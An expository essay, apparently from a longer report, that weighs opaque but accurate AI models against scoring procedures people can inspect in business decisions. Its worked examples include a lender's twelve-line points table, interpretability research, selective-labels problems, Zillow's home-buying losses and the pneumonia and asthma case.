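# Opaque AI outputs or procedures that can be inspected: the choice in business decisions

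## The choice a business faces, and the terms in which it is argued

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whom to lend to, whom to hire, what to charge and what to plan for. Some of these systems give accurate answers but nobody can follow how they reach them, while others work through steps that people can read, argue about and change. A business that could use either kind must decide whether to rely on a record of good results or on a procedure it can inspect. A procedure here means the steps and criteria the business uses to reach a decision, including what its staff do before and after the software runs.

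A lender can score applicants for personal loans with a twelve-line points table, or with a model that predicts default better but that none of its staff can follow. With the example table below, the lender approves anyone who reaches 50 points.

| Line | What the application shows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No missed payment in the past two years | 20 |
| 2 | One missed payment in the past two years | 8 |
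| 3 | Debt payments under 20% of income | 18 |
| 4 | Debt payments of 20% to 40% of income | 9 |
| 5 | Oldest account more than five years old | 12 |
| 6 | Oldest account two to five years old | 6 |
| 7 | Same employer for two years or more | 10 |
| 8 | Loan smaller than a quarter of annual income | 10 |
| 9 | Savings of at least one month's income | 5 |
| 10 | Three or more credit applications in the past six months | −8 |
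| 11 | An overdrawn account in the past three months | −5 |
| 12 | A court judgment for debt in the past six years | −25 |

One applicant missed a single payment last year, spends a quarter of her income on debts and opened her oldest account seven years ago. She has held the same job for three years and wants to borrow a fifth of her annual income. She scores 8, 9, 12, 10 and 10 points on these five measures, for a total of 49, and the lender turns her down. Anyone at the lender can tell her why, and that getting her debt payments under a fifth of her income would have raised her score to 58.

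The other model takes the same application, along with a few hundred further facts about her accounts, and returns a probability of default, say 6.1%. Over many loans, it separates good borrowers from bad ones better than the table does, but nobody at the lender can say where the 6.1% came from. The model is a black box, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision concerns.

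### How a model comes to be unreadable

Engineers produced the better model by training it on past loans, without anyone writing its rules. They gathered records of, say, 200,000 loans, each showing what the lender knew at the time and whether the borrower repaid. They chose a measure of error and a type of model, which is in effect a formula with many blanks. A program then filled the blanks with numbers, predicted the outcome of each loan, measured the error, and adjusted the numbers to reduce it. It repeated this many times. The engineers then tested the model on loans they had held back, to check that it had learned something about borrowers in general and had not just memorised the records.

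*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of all uses of AI. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. In a lending model, each tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions and ends in a small number that is added to the applicant's score. A model with 600 trees of eight endings each has 4,800 endings. A person can read any one tree in seconds, but debt may appear in 300 of them, with a different threshold in each and after different questions. The effect of debt therefore isn't recorded in any one place and comes only from adding up the trees' numbers.

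Neural networks are harder still to understand. They pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training sets the strength of each connection, or weight. Large models have billions of these weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, that the model's behaviour emerges from it, and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

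A trained model can still be readable. Training could have produced the points in the lender's table from the same 200,000 loans. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real example, a list of three if-then rules that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes to predict whether they will be arrested again. An algorithm found the list by searching the data, although it looks like a rule of thumb that somebody made up.

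The scoring model does one job, turning a fixed set of facts into one number. The lender will also encounter language models, which take text and return text. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next fragment, then train it further to follow instructions. The lender might give it six months of bank statements and ask whether the applicant's income looks steady. Anything in the statements may affect the answer, so there is no fixed list of inputs. The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, but fluent reasoning doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

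An agent is usually a language model that runs in a loop and can act by using tools. It could fetch the applicant's credit file, email her for a missing payslip and enter a decision in the lender's records. People then have to follow a series of actions, and an early mistake, such as fetching the file of somebody with the same name, spoils every later step.

Agents are already common in finance, mostly in modest roles. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a newer edition of the same survey, which the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Of these 105 firms, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined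 rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even including plans for the coming year. So for now, a lender's agent is much more likely to prepare the file than to decide on it. The mix of models has probably changed too. Generative AI, the class that includes language models, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026.

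### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin says a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary and its owner will not show it. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. A contract, a regulator or a court can force an owner to disclose a model, but disclosure does not make 4,800 tree endings understandable. Conversely, a secret score that a lender buys could be a simple table of twelve lines.

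Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Outsiders, who have had to infer the tool's form from its outputs, have established that its score does not account for how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges who use the score do not know this. One line in a manual would inform them, so the tool's complexity is not the reason they don't know.

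A lender will have bought much of the AI it runs. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 17% in 2022. They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most consequential, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances.

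Secrecy surely explains some of the gap between 24% and 77%, but the figures are firms' ratings of their own knowledge. Firms may well buy the most complex models, especially large language models, and build the simpler ones themselves, so complexity could explain part of the gap too. Deep knowledge of an in-house model also does not necessarily mean that anyone can read it. A team may know the model's data, test results and weak spots thoroughly and still be unable to say why one applicant got 6.1%.

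### What "interpretable" can mean

People who want something better than a black box usually ask for an interpretable model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the research literature and found no agreed meaning for "interpretable". Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons and called models interpretable on different grounds. Their reasons all arose from a mismatch between the score that training optimises and what people want in practice. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and legality, but only productivity is easy to put into a formula.

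Lipton's main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model. Transparency has three levels.

Simulatability is the strictest standard. A model meets it if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. For the twelve-line table, this takes less than a minute. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human patience is limited enough that any reasonable limit would rule out a large model. Lipton also notes that a large model may need only a few steps to make a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with 100,000 endings is far too big for a person to take in, yet any one applicant passes through only about 17 questions. An applicant who wants to understand her own refusal needs to see only those 17,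 while the lender's risk committee needs to see the whole tree because it is responsible for the decisions on all applicants.

Decomposability requires that each part of the model, meaning each input, number and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. In the table, for example, line 7 is about steady employment and is worth 10 points. Even a very simple formula fails this test if engineers built its inputs from other inputs by steps no outsider would recognise. Lipton warns that the weights in a formula can look more meaningful than they are. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination is easy to read, but it can make vaccination appear to raise the risk or to lower it, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

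Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained rather than the finished model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This matters to a lender that retrains every quarter and wants its decisions about people to stay much the same from one model to the next.

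This vocabulary is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and sorts its models by Lipton's three levels. These levels can be measured, though *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports no standard protocol. It uses a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable moved within a range. A lender could run a similar test with its own staff. If ten loan officers, given the scoring model and twenty files, cannot reproduce the scores, the model is not simulatable at that lender.

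Rudin's definition is looser and perhaps more useful to a business. She thinks no single definition can work for every field, because what helps people differs between fields. She calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. She puts such models on a spectrum. At one end, people understand how all the variables work together. These models can have only a few variables, since on the estimate she cites people can handle only about seven things at once. At the other end, the constraints are light. For example, the lender might constrain its 600 trees so that an extra missed payment never improves a score. People still couldn't read the model, but the lender could make one statement about it that is always true.

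### Five properties, and four systems that have some of them

Arguments about black boxes tend to conflate several things a business might want, so it helps to define them separately. A model is *interpretable* when a person can read and follow its own structure, which is roughly Lipton's simulatability and decomposability together.

A model is *explained after the fact* when a separate method explains an output without making the model readable. This post-hoc explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. Rudin points out that an explanation can be unfaithful even when it matches a model's outputs almost perfectly, because it can rely on quite different factors. For example, "You were refused because you rent" may fit nearly every refusal if renters tend to have short credit histories and the model looks only at the histories.

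A system is *auditable* when an independent person has enough records and access to check what happened and whether it met a stated standard. People *can reason about* a procedure when someone who knows it can work out what it will do in a new case and what a given change would alter. A procedure is *correctable* when someone can make a targeted change to it without unintended effects elsewhere.

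The twelve-line table does well on all five, so it is a poor test of whether they differ. The differences appear in four other systems.

| System | Interpretable | Explained after the fact | Auditable | People can reason about it | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model with perfect logs | No | Yes, perhaps unfaithfully | Yes, against standards about inputs and results | No | By retraining, or by adding a rule on top |
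| 5,000 interacting rules | One rule at a time | No need: the record of rules applied is the reason | Yes | About past cases, hardly about changes | Easy to edit, hard to contain |
| Linear model with 500 inputs | One weight at a time | No need: the sum shows each input's share | Yes | Yes, for one input at a time | In part |
| Human loan officer | No | Yes, perhaps unfaithfully | As far as the notes go | Roughly | By instruction, with uncertain effect |

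If the lender keeps its 600 trees and records each application as it arrived, the version of the model, the score, and who saw it and when, an auditor can check whether the same version scored everybody in March, whether running a file again gives the same score, and how refusal rates compare between younger and older applicants with similar incomes. The auditor can also use the logs to find faults outside the model, which may be frequent. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if the people entering them mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all forms contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). But the auditor cannot check a standard about the grounds for a decision, such as "no refusal rests on where the applicant lives", just by reading the logs. Staff can run a new case through the model and see the result, but that is different from working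 out beforehand what the model will do. If they find a fault and retrain the model, the scores of people the fault never affected will change too. The dependable repair is to add a rule on top, such as one that sends every refused applicant under 25 to a loan officer, which changes the procedure but not the model.

The 5,000 rules are the opposite case, familiar to anyone who has dealt with an old benefits office or insurer. Every rule is in plain English. The lender can print them out, and it can faithfully explain any past decision by listing the rules that applied, in order. Yet Lipton counts unwieldy rule lists among the models that may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey from 2020, likewise observes that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision by thought. Changing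 the rules is even harder than reading them. Hardly anyone can work out what a change will do, because 5,000 rules make about 12.5 million pairs, and any pair may interact. Suppose rule 212 exempts recent graduates from the minimum credit history, and rule 3,040 sets a lower loan ceiling for anyone holding an exemption. An employee who widens rule 212 to help more applicants also lowers the ceiling for people who never needed the exemption.

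A linear model with 500 inputs is also too large to hold in mind at once. Unlike with the rules, though, a reader can work out the effect of changing one input without looking at the others. If each year with the same employer carries a weight of 0.8, three more years add 2.4 points to any applicant's score. But inputs seldom change alone. Income probably figures in a dozen of them, including a monthly amount, a ratio to debt and a change since last year, and a raise shifts them all. Related inputs also make the model harder to correct. Suppose the lender finds that average income in the applicant's postcode is lowering the scores of people from poor districts, and sets that weight to zero. It can compute exactly how far each score will move. But house value and distance to the nearest branch still carry much of the same information, and if the lender retrains the model, their weights are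 likely to grow and restore the effect it tried to remove.

Most lenders trusted loan officers long before they had any of these systems. Lipton remarks that humans exhibit none of his three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through an officer's calculations or say what each part of the officer's brain contributed. People offer post-hoc explanations, and they may not explain a decision by the same process they used to make it. Lipton mentions hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised discrimination by race or sex. An officer is also harder to audit than a logged model in one respect, because the officer can't judge the same file again with a fresh mind. But an officer can take a one-sentence correction, such as "stop marking people down for gaps when they were caring for a parent", and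 apply it sensibly to cases the speaker never thought of, though the officer may also agree to it and change nothing.

A lender that rejects a model whose reasoning people can't inspect, but keeps loan officers whose reasoning they can't inspect either, may simply be inconsistent. It may also be relying on the parts of the procedure around the officers that people can inspect: a written lending policy, a second signature on large loans, and a manager who hears complaints.

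### Judging by results or by steps

Whether people can read a system is a separate question from how they built it and what they judge it by. The research organisation Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Outcome-based systems are optimised end to end, meaning that training adjusts everything at once to improve the final result, and people supervise only that result. Process-based systems consist of steps that humans understand, and people supervise the reasoning at each step.

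Ought's example of the process-based extreme is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had never watched it unfold in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at chess, Go and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules, is at the opposite extreme. It has three networks, one of which nominally predicts how the state of the game will change. But training adjusts all three together for the final result, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game. The labels on a system diagram are therefore weak evidence of what each part does.

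Ought applies the spectrum to a business decision advisor, a system that recommends trades, product launches and hires, and describes it in three versions.

In the outcome-based version, a business trains a neural network in the style of MuZero on returns, or on some other long-term measure it cares about. The network learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. If it recommends launching a product in March, the only reason anyone can give for choosing March may be that such recommendations have produced good results.

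In the process-based version, the system learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before anyone knows how they will turn out. AI tools help the supervisor make a thorough evaluation in advance, which for a launch might mean estimating demand, checking what competitors are planning and listing what could go wrong. The recommendation is then about as good as that evaluation, and the business can examine the evaluation and dispute any part of it.

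The version in between imitates human choices made in advance, as the process-based one does, but uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good. If the supervisor's evaluation leaves March, May and September as options, for example, the predictor might pick May. Nobody would know why, but the unexplained part of the decision could do only limited harm, since people had reasons to accept any of the three dates. The limit depends on how strictly the supervisor screens, because if nearly everything passes as "similarly good", the predictor effectively determines the business's decisions.

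Ought prefers the process end, for safety and because many important decisions yield no usable outcomes to learn from, but it expects most systems to fall somewhere between the two ends. The lender's two options show how a system can combine process and outcomes. People chose which lines the twelve-line table could include, but if its points came from fitting past defaults, then outcomes rather than anyone's judgement determined that steady employment earns 10 points and savings earn 5. An unreadable network can also be part of a process-based system. Ought's own sketch of a process-based search engine breaks the judgement of a search result into questions, such as whether its author is an expert in the field, and then trains a neural network to answer each one.

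The lender could use the same arrangement. One network extracts monthly income from bank statements, a second estimates regular spending, and a short written rule compares what is left with the repayment. Nobody can read the networks, but a person can check their figures against the statements. Ought describes how joint training can undermine this kind of arrangement. Training the parts together almost always improves any single measure of the whole, so somebody at the lender will eventually propose it. If the lender then tunes both networks jointly to reduce defaults, the "income" figure will drift towards whatever number produces the best final decisions, and it may stop being the applicant's income.

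## The case for accepting accurate outputs without reasons

If the lender's "income" figure stops measuring income and defaults fall anyway, the lender might not mind. It wanted fewer defaults, and it got them. People who defend opaque systems build on this attitude, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A business makes a decision for the sake of its results.
2. The business can measure those results.
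3. When it does, the opaque system's results turn out better than those of the alternatives.
4. The people who would otherwise decide are no more transparent than the system, so its opacity is no reason to prefer them.
5. A business that refuses the system therefore loses money or harms people, and gets nothing in return.

Suppose the lender makes 20,000 loans a year, a default costs it £6,000, and 4% of borrowers default under the points table but only 3% would under the 600 trees. Keeping the table then leads to 200 extra defaults a year, which cost the lender £1.2 million. Applicants can lose too. Under the table's rules, the woman who scored 49 points was refused a loan and given a clear reason. The opaque model estimated her chance of default at 6.1%, which many lenders would accept, and she would probably have preferred a loan to an explanation.

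The argument assumes that no readable model would do as well as the trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies that this is generally true. If a readable model matched the trees on the lender's data, the £1.2 million would disappear. But we can grant the assumption for now, because the rest of the argument has problems too.

### Four ways of making the argument

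This argument predates most of the systems it is now used to defend. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that statisticians assumed a formula for how their data arose and rarely checked whether it predicted anything. Thirteen years as a consultant had convinced him that a model should be judged by its accuracy on data that was not used to fit it.

One of Breiman's examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient will survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each variable a weight, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many partly randomised decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Judging by the regression's weights, variables 7 and 11 appeared to matter most, but a regression using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, more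 often than predicting that everyone survives. Breiman then scrambled the forest's variables one at a time to see how much its error rate rose. Variables 12 and 17 appeared to matter most on this test, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time.

The readable model therefore gave a clear but wrong account of what mattered. Breiman concluded that the goal is accurate information, which a model can provide without being simple. The forest's lead over the regression, however, amounts to only about eight of the 155 patients. Breiman also advised trying to understand why a model works, after first going for accuracy.

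Some philosophers of medicine defend opaque models on different grounds. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons had a persuasive theory that radical mastectomy should make cancer less likely to return because it removed as much tissue as possible, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In such a field, people who insist on explanations will tend to choose the treatment with the most persuasive one, which harms patients.

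This version applies only where people understand causes poorly. Lending probably qualifies, since people default because of illness, divorce and lost jobs that a lender can't predict from an application form. This version also requires a business to test the system on the exact task it will perform. Suppose the lender phones borrowers every month after they lose a job, and the calls keep most of them paying. A model trained on the lender's records will correctly rate these borrowers as fairly safe. But if the lender uses those ratings to decide whom to phone, it will stop phoning them, and more will default.

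Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a black box problem to solve. Like Lipton, she finds no precise meaning in "interpretability". She argues that people often want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they should pursue that purpose directly. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, can compare refusal rates among similar applicants without inspecting its model. This is good advice when outsiders can tell from the results whether the aim has been met. It is less helpful to a lender that wants to work out how its model will treat a new kind of applicant, because being able to reason about the model is then the aim itself.

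Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, say in most detail what could take the place of understanding. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

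- Developers have checked the system against known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results reflect the core features of the model and are not an artefact of its simplifications.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure that people can consult.
- Experts in the field have judged the system and its outputs.

They also argue against using a second program to explain the first. Staff who cannot follow the black box need some reason to believe that the second program describes it correctly, and if they cannot follow the second program either, they have the same problem again. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to the twelve-line table, which needs no second program.

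Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves. Durán and Jongsma say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere in the paper they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they call their account a genuine alternative to transparency, so presumably they hold the first view. They add that their list of indicators is open to additions and supports different degrees of trust. That makes their position more plausible but harder to apply, because they do not rank the indicators. A lender with good test results and doubtful experts would not know how much to trust its model.

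### Whether results are all that matters

Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. To keep the babies safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm, but its accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right.

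A default probability also doesn't settle whether to lend. If a repaid loan earns the lender £800 and a default costs it £6,000, it breaks even on applicants with an 11.8% chance of default, and the applicant at 6.1% gets her loan. If a repaid loan earns only £300, the break-even point falls to 4.8% and the lender refuses her. The lender also has to decide whether to accept some loss to lend to people other lenders ignore. None of this is in the model, so an opaque score does little harm here as long as people set the cut-off openly.

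Accepting outputs without reasons becomes a problem when the system recommends an action instead of predicting an outcome. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find out whether it does. An opaque lending system that returned only "refuse" could also hide the lender's trade-offs, even from the lender. Even if the purpose of a decision is to get good results, somebody has to say which results count as good, and the people affected may disagree.

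Finance professionals seem to care a great deal about accuracy. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty of them between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees treated both accuracy and compliance as conditions of deploying a system, and ease of understanding often determined whether anybody used it. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial product without explainability would not get approval. Legal duties to give reasons can therefore rule out an opaque system before anyone compares results.

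Banks can more easily use accurate but opaque models where regulators ask fewer questions. One developer said that a bank in Asia scored customers with a black-box model and expanded its credit card base by 40%. An AI vendor said that regulators in the region rarely asked how a model worked.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common these views are. The researchers recruited through their own network, social media and referrals, and most participants came from European institutions, which operate under strict rules. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyze them statistically. Nobody could verify what the interviewees said, and people may be reluctant to mention abandoned projects. Still, the interviewees did not describe accuracy as sufficient, even though they had strong commercial reasons to value results.

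### Whether a business can measure its results

The lender could compare its two models by assigning applicants to them at random and counting the defaults. To tell a 3% default rate from a 4% one, it needs this many loans in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

The 1.96 limits the lender to a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle bracket reflects how much the two default rates vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many loans. At 20,000 loans a year, the lender can fill both groups in a little over six months. If most defaults appear within a year, it will know the result about eighteen months after starting.

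A firm that makes three acquisitions a year makes too few to run this test, so the argument from results fails for it. Suppose an AI adviser raised the share of acquisitions that succeed from 50% to 70%, a very large improvement. The same formula requires 91 acquisitions in each group, and the firm would need about sixty years to fill the two groups. After five years it would have fifteen deals, too few to reliably tell a good adviser from a lucky one. It could study other firms' deals, but it would have to assume that they resemble its own.

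Even the lender will know that the trees work on average long before it knows whether they work for young borrowers. If people under 25 take out 5% of its loans, checking that they benefit from the same one-point improvement requires 106,000 loans in each group, or more than ten years of lending.

A random trial is slow and means making some worse loans on purpose, so the lender may prefer to test the trees on its old applications. But it has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, a problem researchers call selective labels.

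Suppose the table approved 6,000 of 10,000 past applicants, and 180 of them defaulted. The trees would also have approved 6,000, including 5,000 of the same people, of whom 100 defaulted. The trees would therefore have turned away 1,000 borrowers, 80 of whom defaulted. They would also have approved 1,000 people whom the table refused, and the trees are better than the table only if fewer than 80 of those people would have defaulted. The lender's own repayment records can't settle this, however many years they cover, because the lender never lent to those people.

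Loan officers can make the records even more misleading. Suppose officers overruled the table for a few applicants with weak scores who seemed reliable in person. The records will show people with weak scores repaying surprisingly well, and a model trained on those records will approve similar applicants whom no officer has met. The lender can find out how often the people it normally refuses would repay by lending to a random sample of them. It will lose money on the bad loans, and some lenders will decide that the information isn't worth the losses.

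### When conditions change

All of these measurements describe the past. Breiman writes that the theory behind algorithmic models assumes only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Next year's applicants may not come from the same distribution, because the economy may have changed. A model trained on loans made when interest rates were low was not trained on data showing how borrowers cope with high ones.

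Véliz and colleagues give an example of how a reliable system can become unreliable even if nobody changes it. An algorithm learns that patients from one postcode, where there is a toxic factory, have more serious cancers. In doubtful cases it rightly favours the more serious diagnosis for them. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still favours that diagnosis. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and the patients recover, so each operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

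Reliability also varies between places. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, and they treat this as a reason to keep experts involved. A lender that buys a score from a supplier has the same reason to test it on its own customers, whatever the supplier's record elsewhere.

Watching the inputs as well as the results helps, because the inputs change first. A project manager at one bank told Evite and colleagues that his team checks its models every quarter, partly to catch problems such as a dip in the input data. Such a check would catch a sudden fall in applicants' reported incomes but miss the closed factory, because patients' postcodes stay the same while what they indicate changes. Someone who could read the algorithm would at least see that it used the postcode and could ask why. In *The Allure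 of Simplicity*, Grote describes two places where opacity in medical models does damage. It can stop people from making sure that a model works outside the setting where its makers tested it, which is the problem here, and it also does damage in decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

### Hurricanes and houses

Hurricane forecasting is close to an ideal case for trusting a model based on its results. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and kept pace with them on storm strength. Forecasters can score a five-day forecast five days later. The forecast doesn't affect the storm's path, and everyone can see where the storm went, so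 no outcomes are missing, as they are for the refused applicants. Changes in the climate and oceans could make the model less accurate, but forecasters who score every storm will notice fairly soon.

Zillow, an American property website, worked with much slower feedback. Its Zillow Offers business used price forecasts to buy homes, then renovated and resold them, often months later. Zillow's filings show that it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. It was buying about three homes for each sale it could use to check its forecasts. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter and announced that it would close the business. The segment lost $881 million before tax that year.

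An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the danger, because sellers choose which offers to accept. On a street of identical homes worth $300,000 each, a model might value half at $285,000 and half at $315,000, so its errors would average zero. If the buyer offers those amounts, owners who know their homes' value will accept only the high offers, and the buyer will lose $15,000 on every home it gets. As with the loans, the cases that produce results are a skewed sample of the cases the model judged.

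It is hard to say how much of Zillow's loss the model caused, because the filings do not separate forecasting errors from deliberate overbidding. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and prices did behave strangely in 2021. But Will Parker and Konrad Putzier reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (The Wall Street Journal, November 2021) that managers had raised offers to buy more homes. Opendoor, a rival, bought even more homes that quarter without a comparable write-down, although it took heavy ones in 2022 when the market turned. Zillow's forecasts were clearly poor, but management's decision to buy homes three times as fast as it sold them turned a forecasting error into a disaster. A readable model would not have prevented that, but a rule limiting purchases until enough earlier homes had sold might have.

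### Whether people are any more transparent

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. Someone judging whether an applicant will repay a loan often relies on hunches that never become conscious beliefs, including whether they liked the applicant in the first few seconds. As Lipton noted, the reasons people give afterwards may not be the real ones, and even honest reasons tend to be short. A person who spent months choosing a house will usually name one decisive factor and say a few words in its defence.

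Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation. They think an algorithm's explanation should resemble those people give each other, which justify an action without describing the mechanism that produced it. But they oppose requiring systems to have internal workings that can be inspected, because this shuts out better systems in the fields that would gain most from them.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces that argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true. If a hospital's surgeons and instruments were equally dirty, the instruments would still need cleaning.

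There are also reasons to ask more of machines than of people. Repairing a machine can require more detail than people usually give when they explain themselves. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers needed to know that the flight software relied on a single sensor. An everyday explanation, that the software pushed the nose down because it registered a stall, would have left that out. Privacy is another reason, since a model has none to invade, whereas an employer would have no right to inspect everything in a loan officer's head even if it could. Scale matters too, because a model repeats the same mistake on every file it processes, while the mistakes of forty loan officers would vary.

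These reasons justify asking for more transparency from a model, but they don't show that a lender should accept any amount of extra error to get it. If the only alternative to the trees is loan officers who decide on private hunches, the lender should compare how well each predicts default, and it can't treat the officers' opacity as an advantage. If the alternative is the twelve-line table, the loan officers' failings are irrelevant.

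## The case for procedures that people can inspect and reason about

On the figures above, keeping the twelve-line table costs the lender £1.2 million a year in extra defaults. Some people would keep it anyway because of what staff and applicants can do with a procedure they can read.

Staff can find errors before they harm anyone. If someone had typed line 10 as +8 instead of −8, a colleague reading the table would notice that it rewarded people for applying everywhere at once.

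They can also work out what the procedure will do in new cases. Line 7 gives 10 points for two years with the same employer, so people who earn a living through several delivery apps won't get those points. Before any of them apply, the lender can decide whether it wants that result.

If it doesn't want that, it can rewrite line 7 and leave the other eleven alone.

Somebody answers for each line. The credit committee's minutes can show who proposed taking off 25 points for a court judgment, and who agreed.

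Lastly, an applicant can dispute the result. If the woman who scored 49 can prove that her one missed payment was her bank's mistake, she gets 20 points instead of 8, which is enough to qualify for the loan.

Finding errors, predicting new cases and making repairs are valuable because they prevent losses, so a lender could reasonably give them up if an opaque model prevented more losses. But some philosophers think a lender owes applicants the chance to dispute a refusal, even if its refusals are nearly always right. Responsibility matters both because people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for and because people harmed by a decision deserve an answer.

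*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) identifies three reasons people want machine decisions explained: to respect the person affected, to help that person get a different result next time, and to debate whether the rules are any good. Selbst and Barocas think only the last reason bears on whether a decision is justified.

### What doctors learned from a readable model

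The best evidence that inspecting a model can prevent harm comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

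The team also trained a less accurate system that produced if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana recalls that the doctors the team consulted thought the pattern was probably real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home.

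Ordinary testing would not have caught this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk predicted their outcomes correctly. The lender that phones borrowers who lose their jobs has the same problem, and a readable model would at least show the lender that job loss appeared to lower the risk of default.

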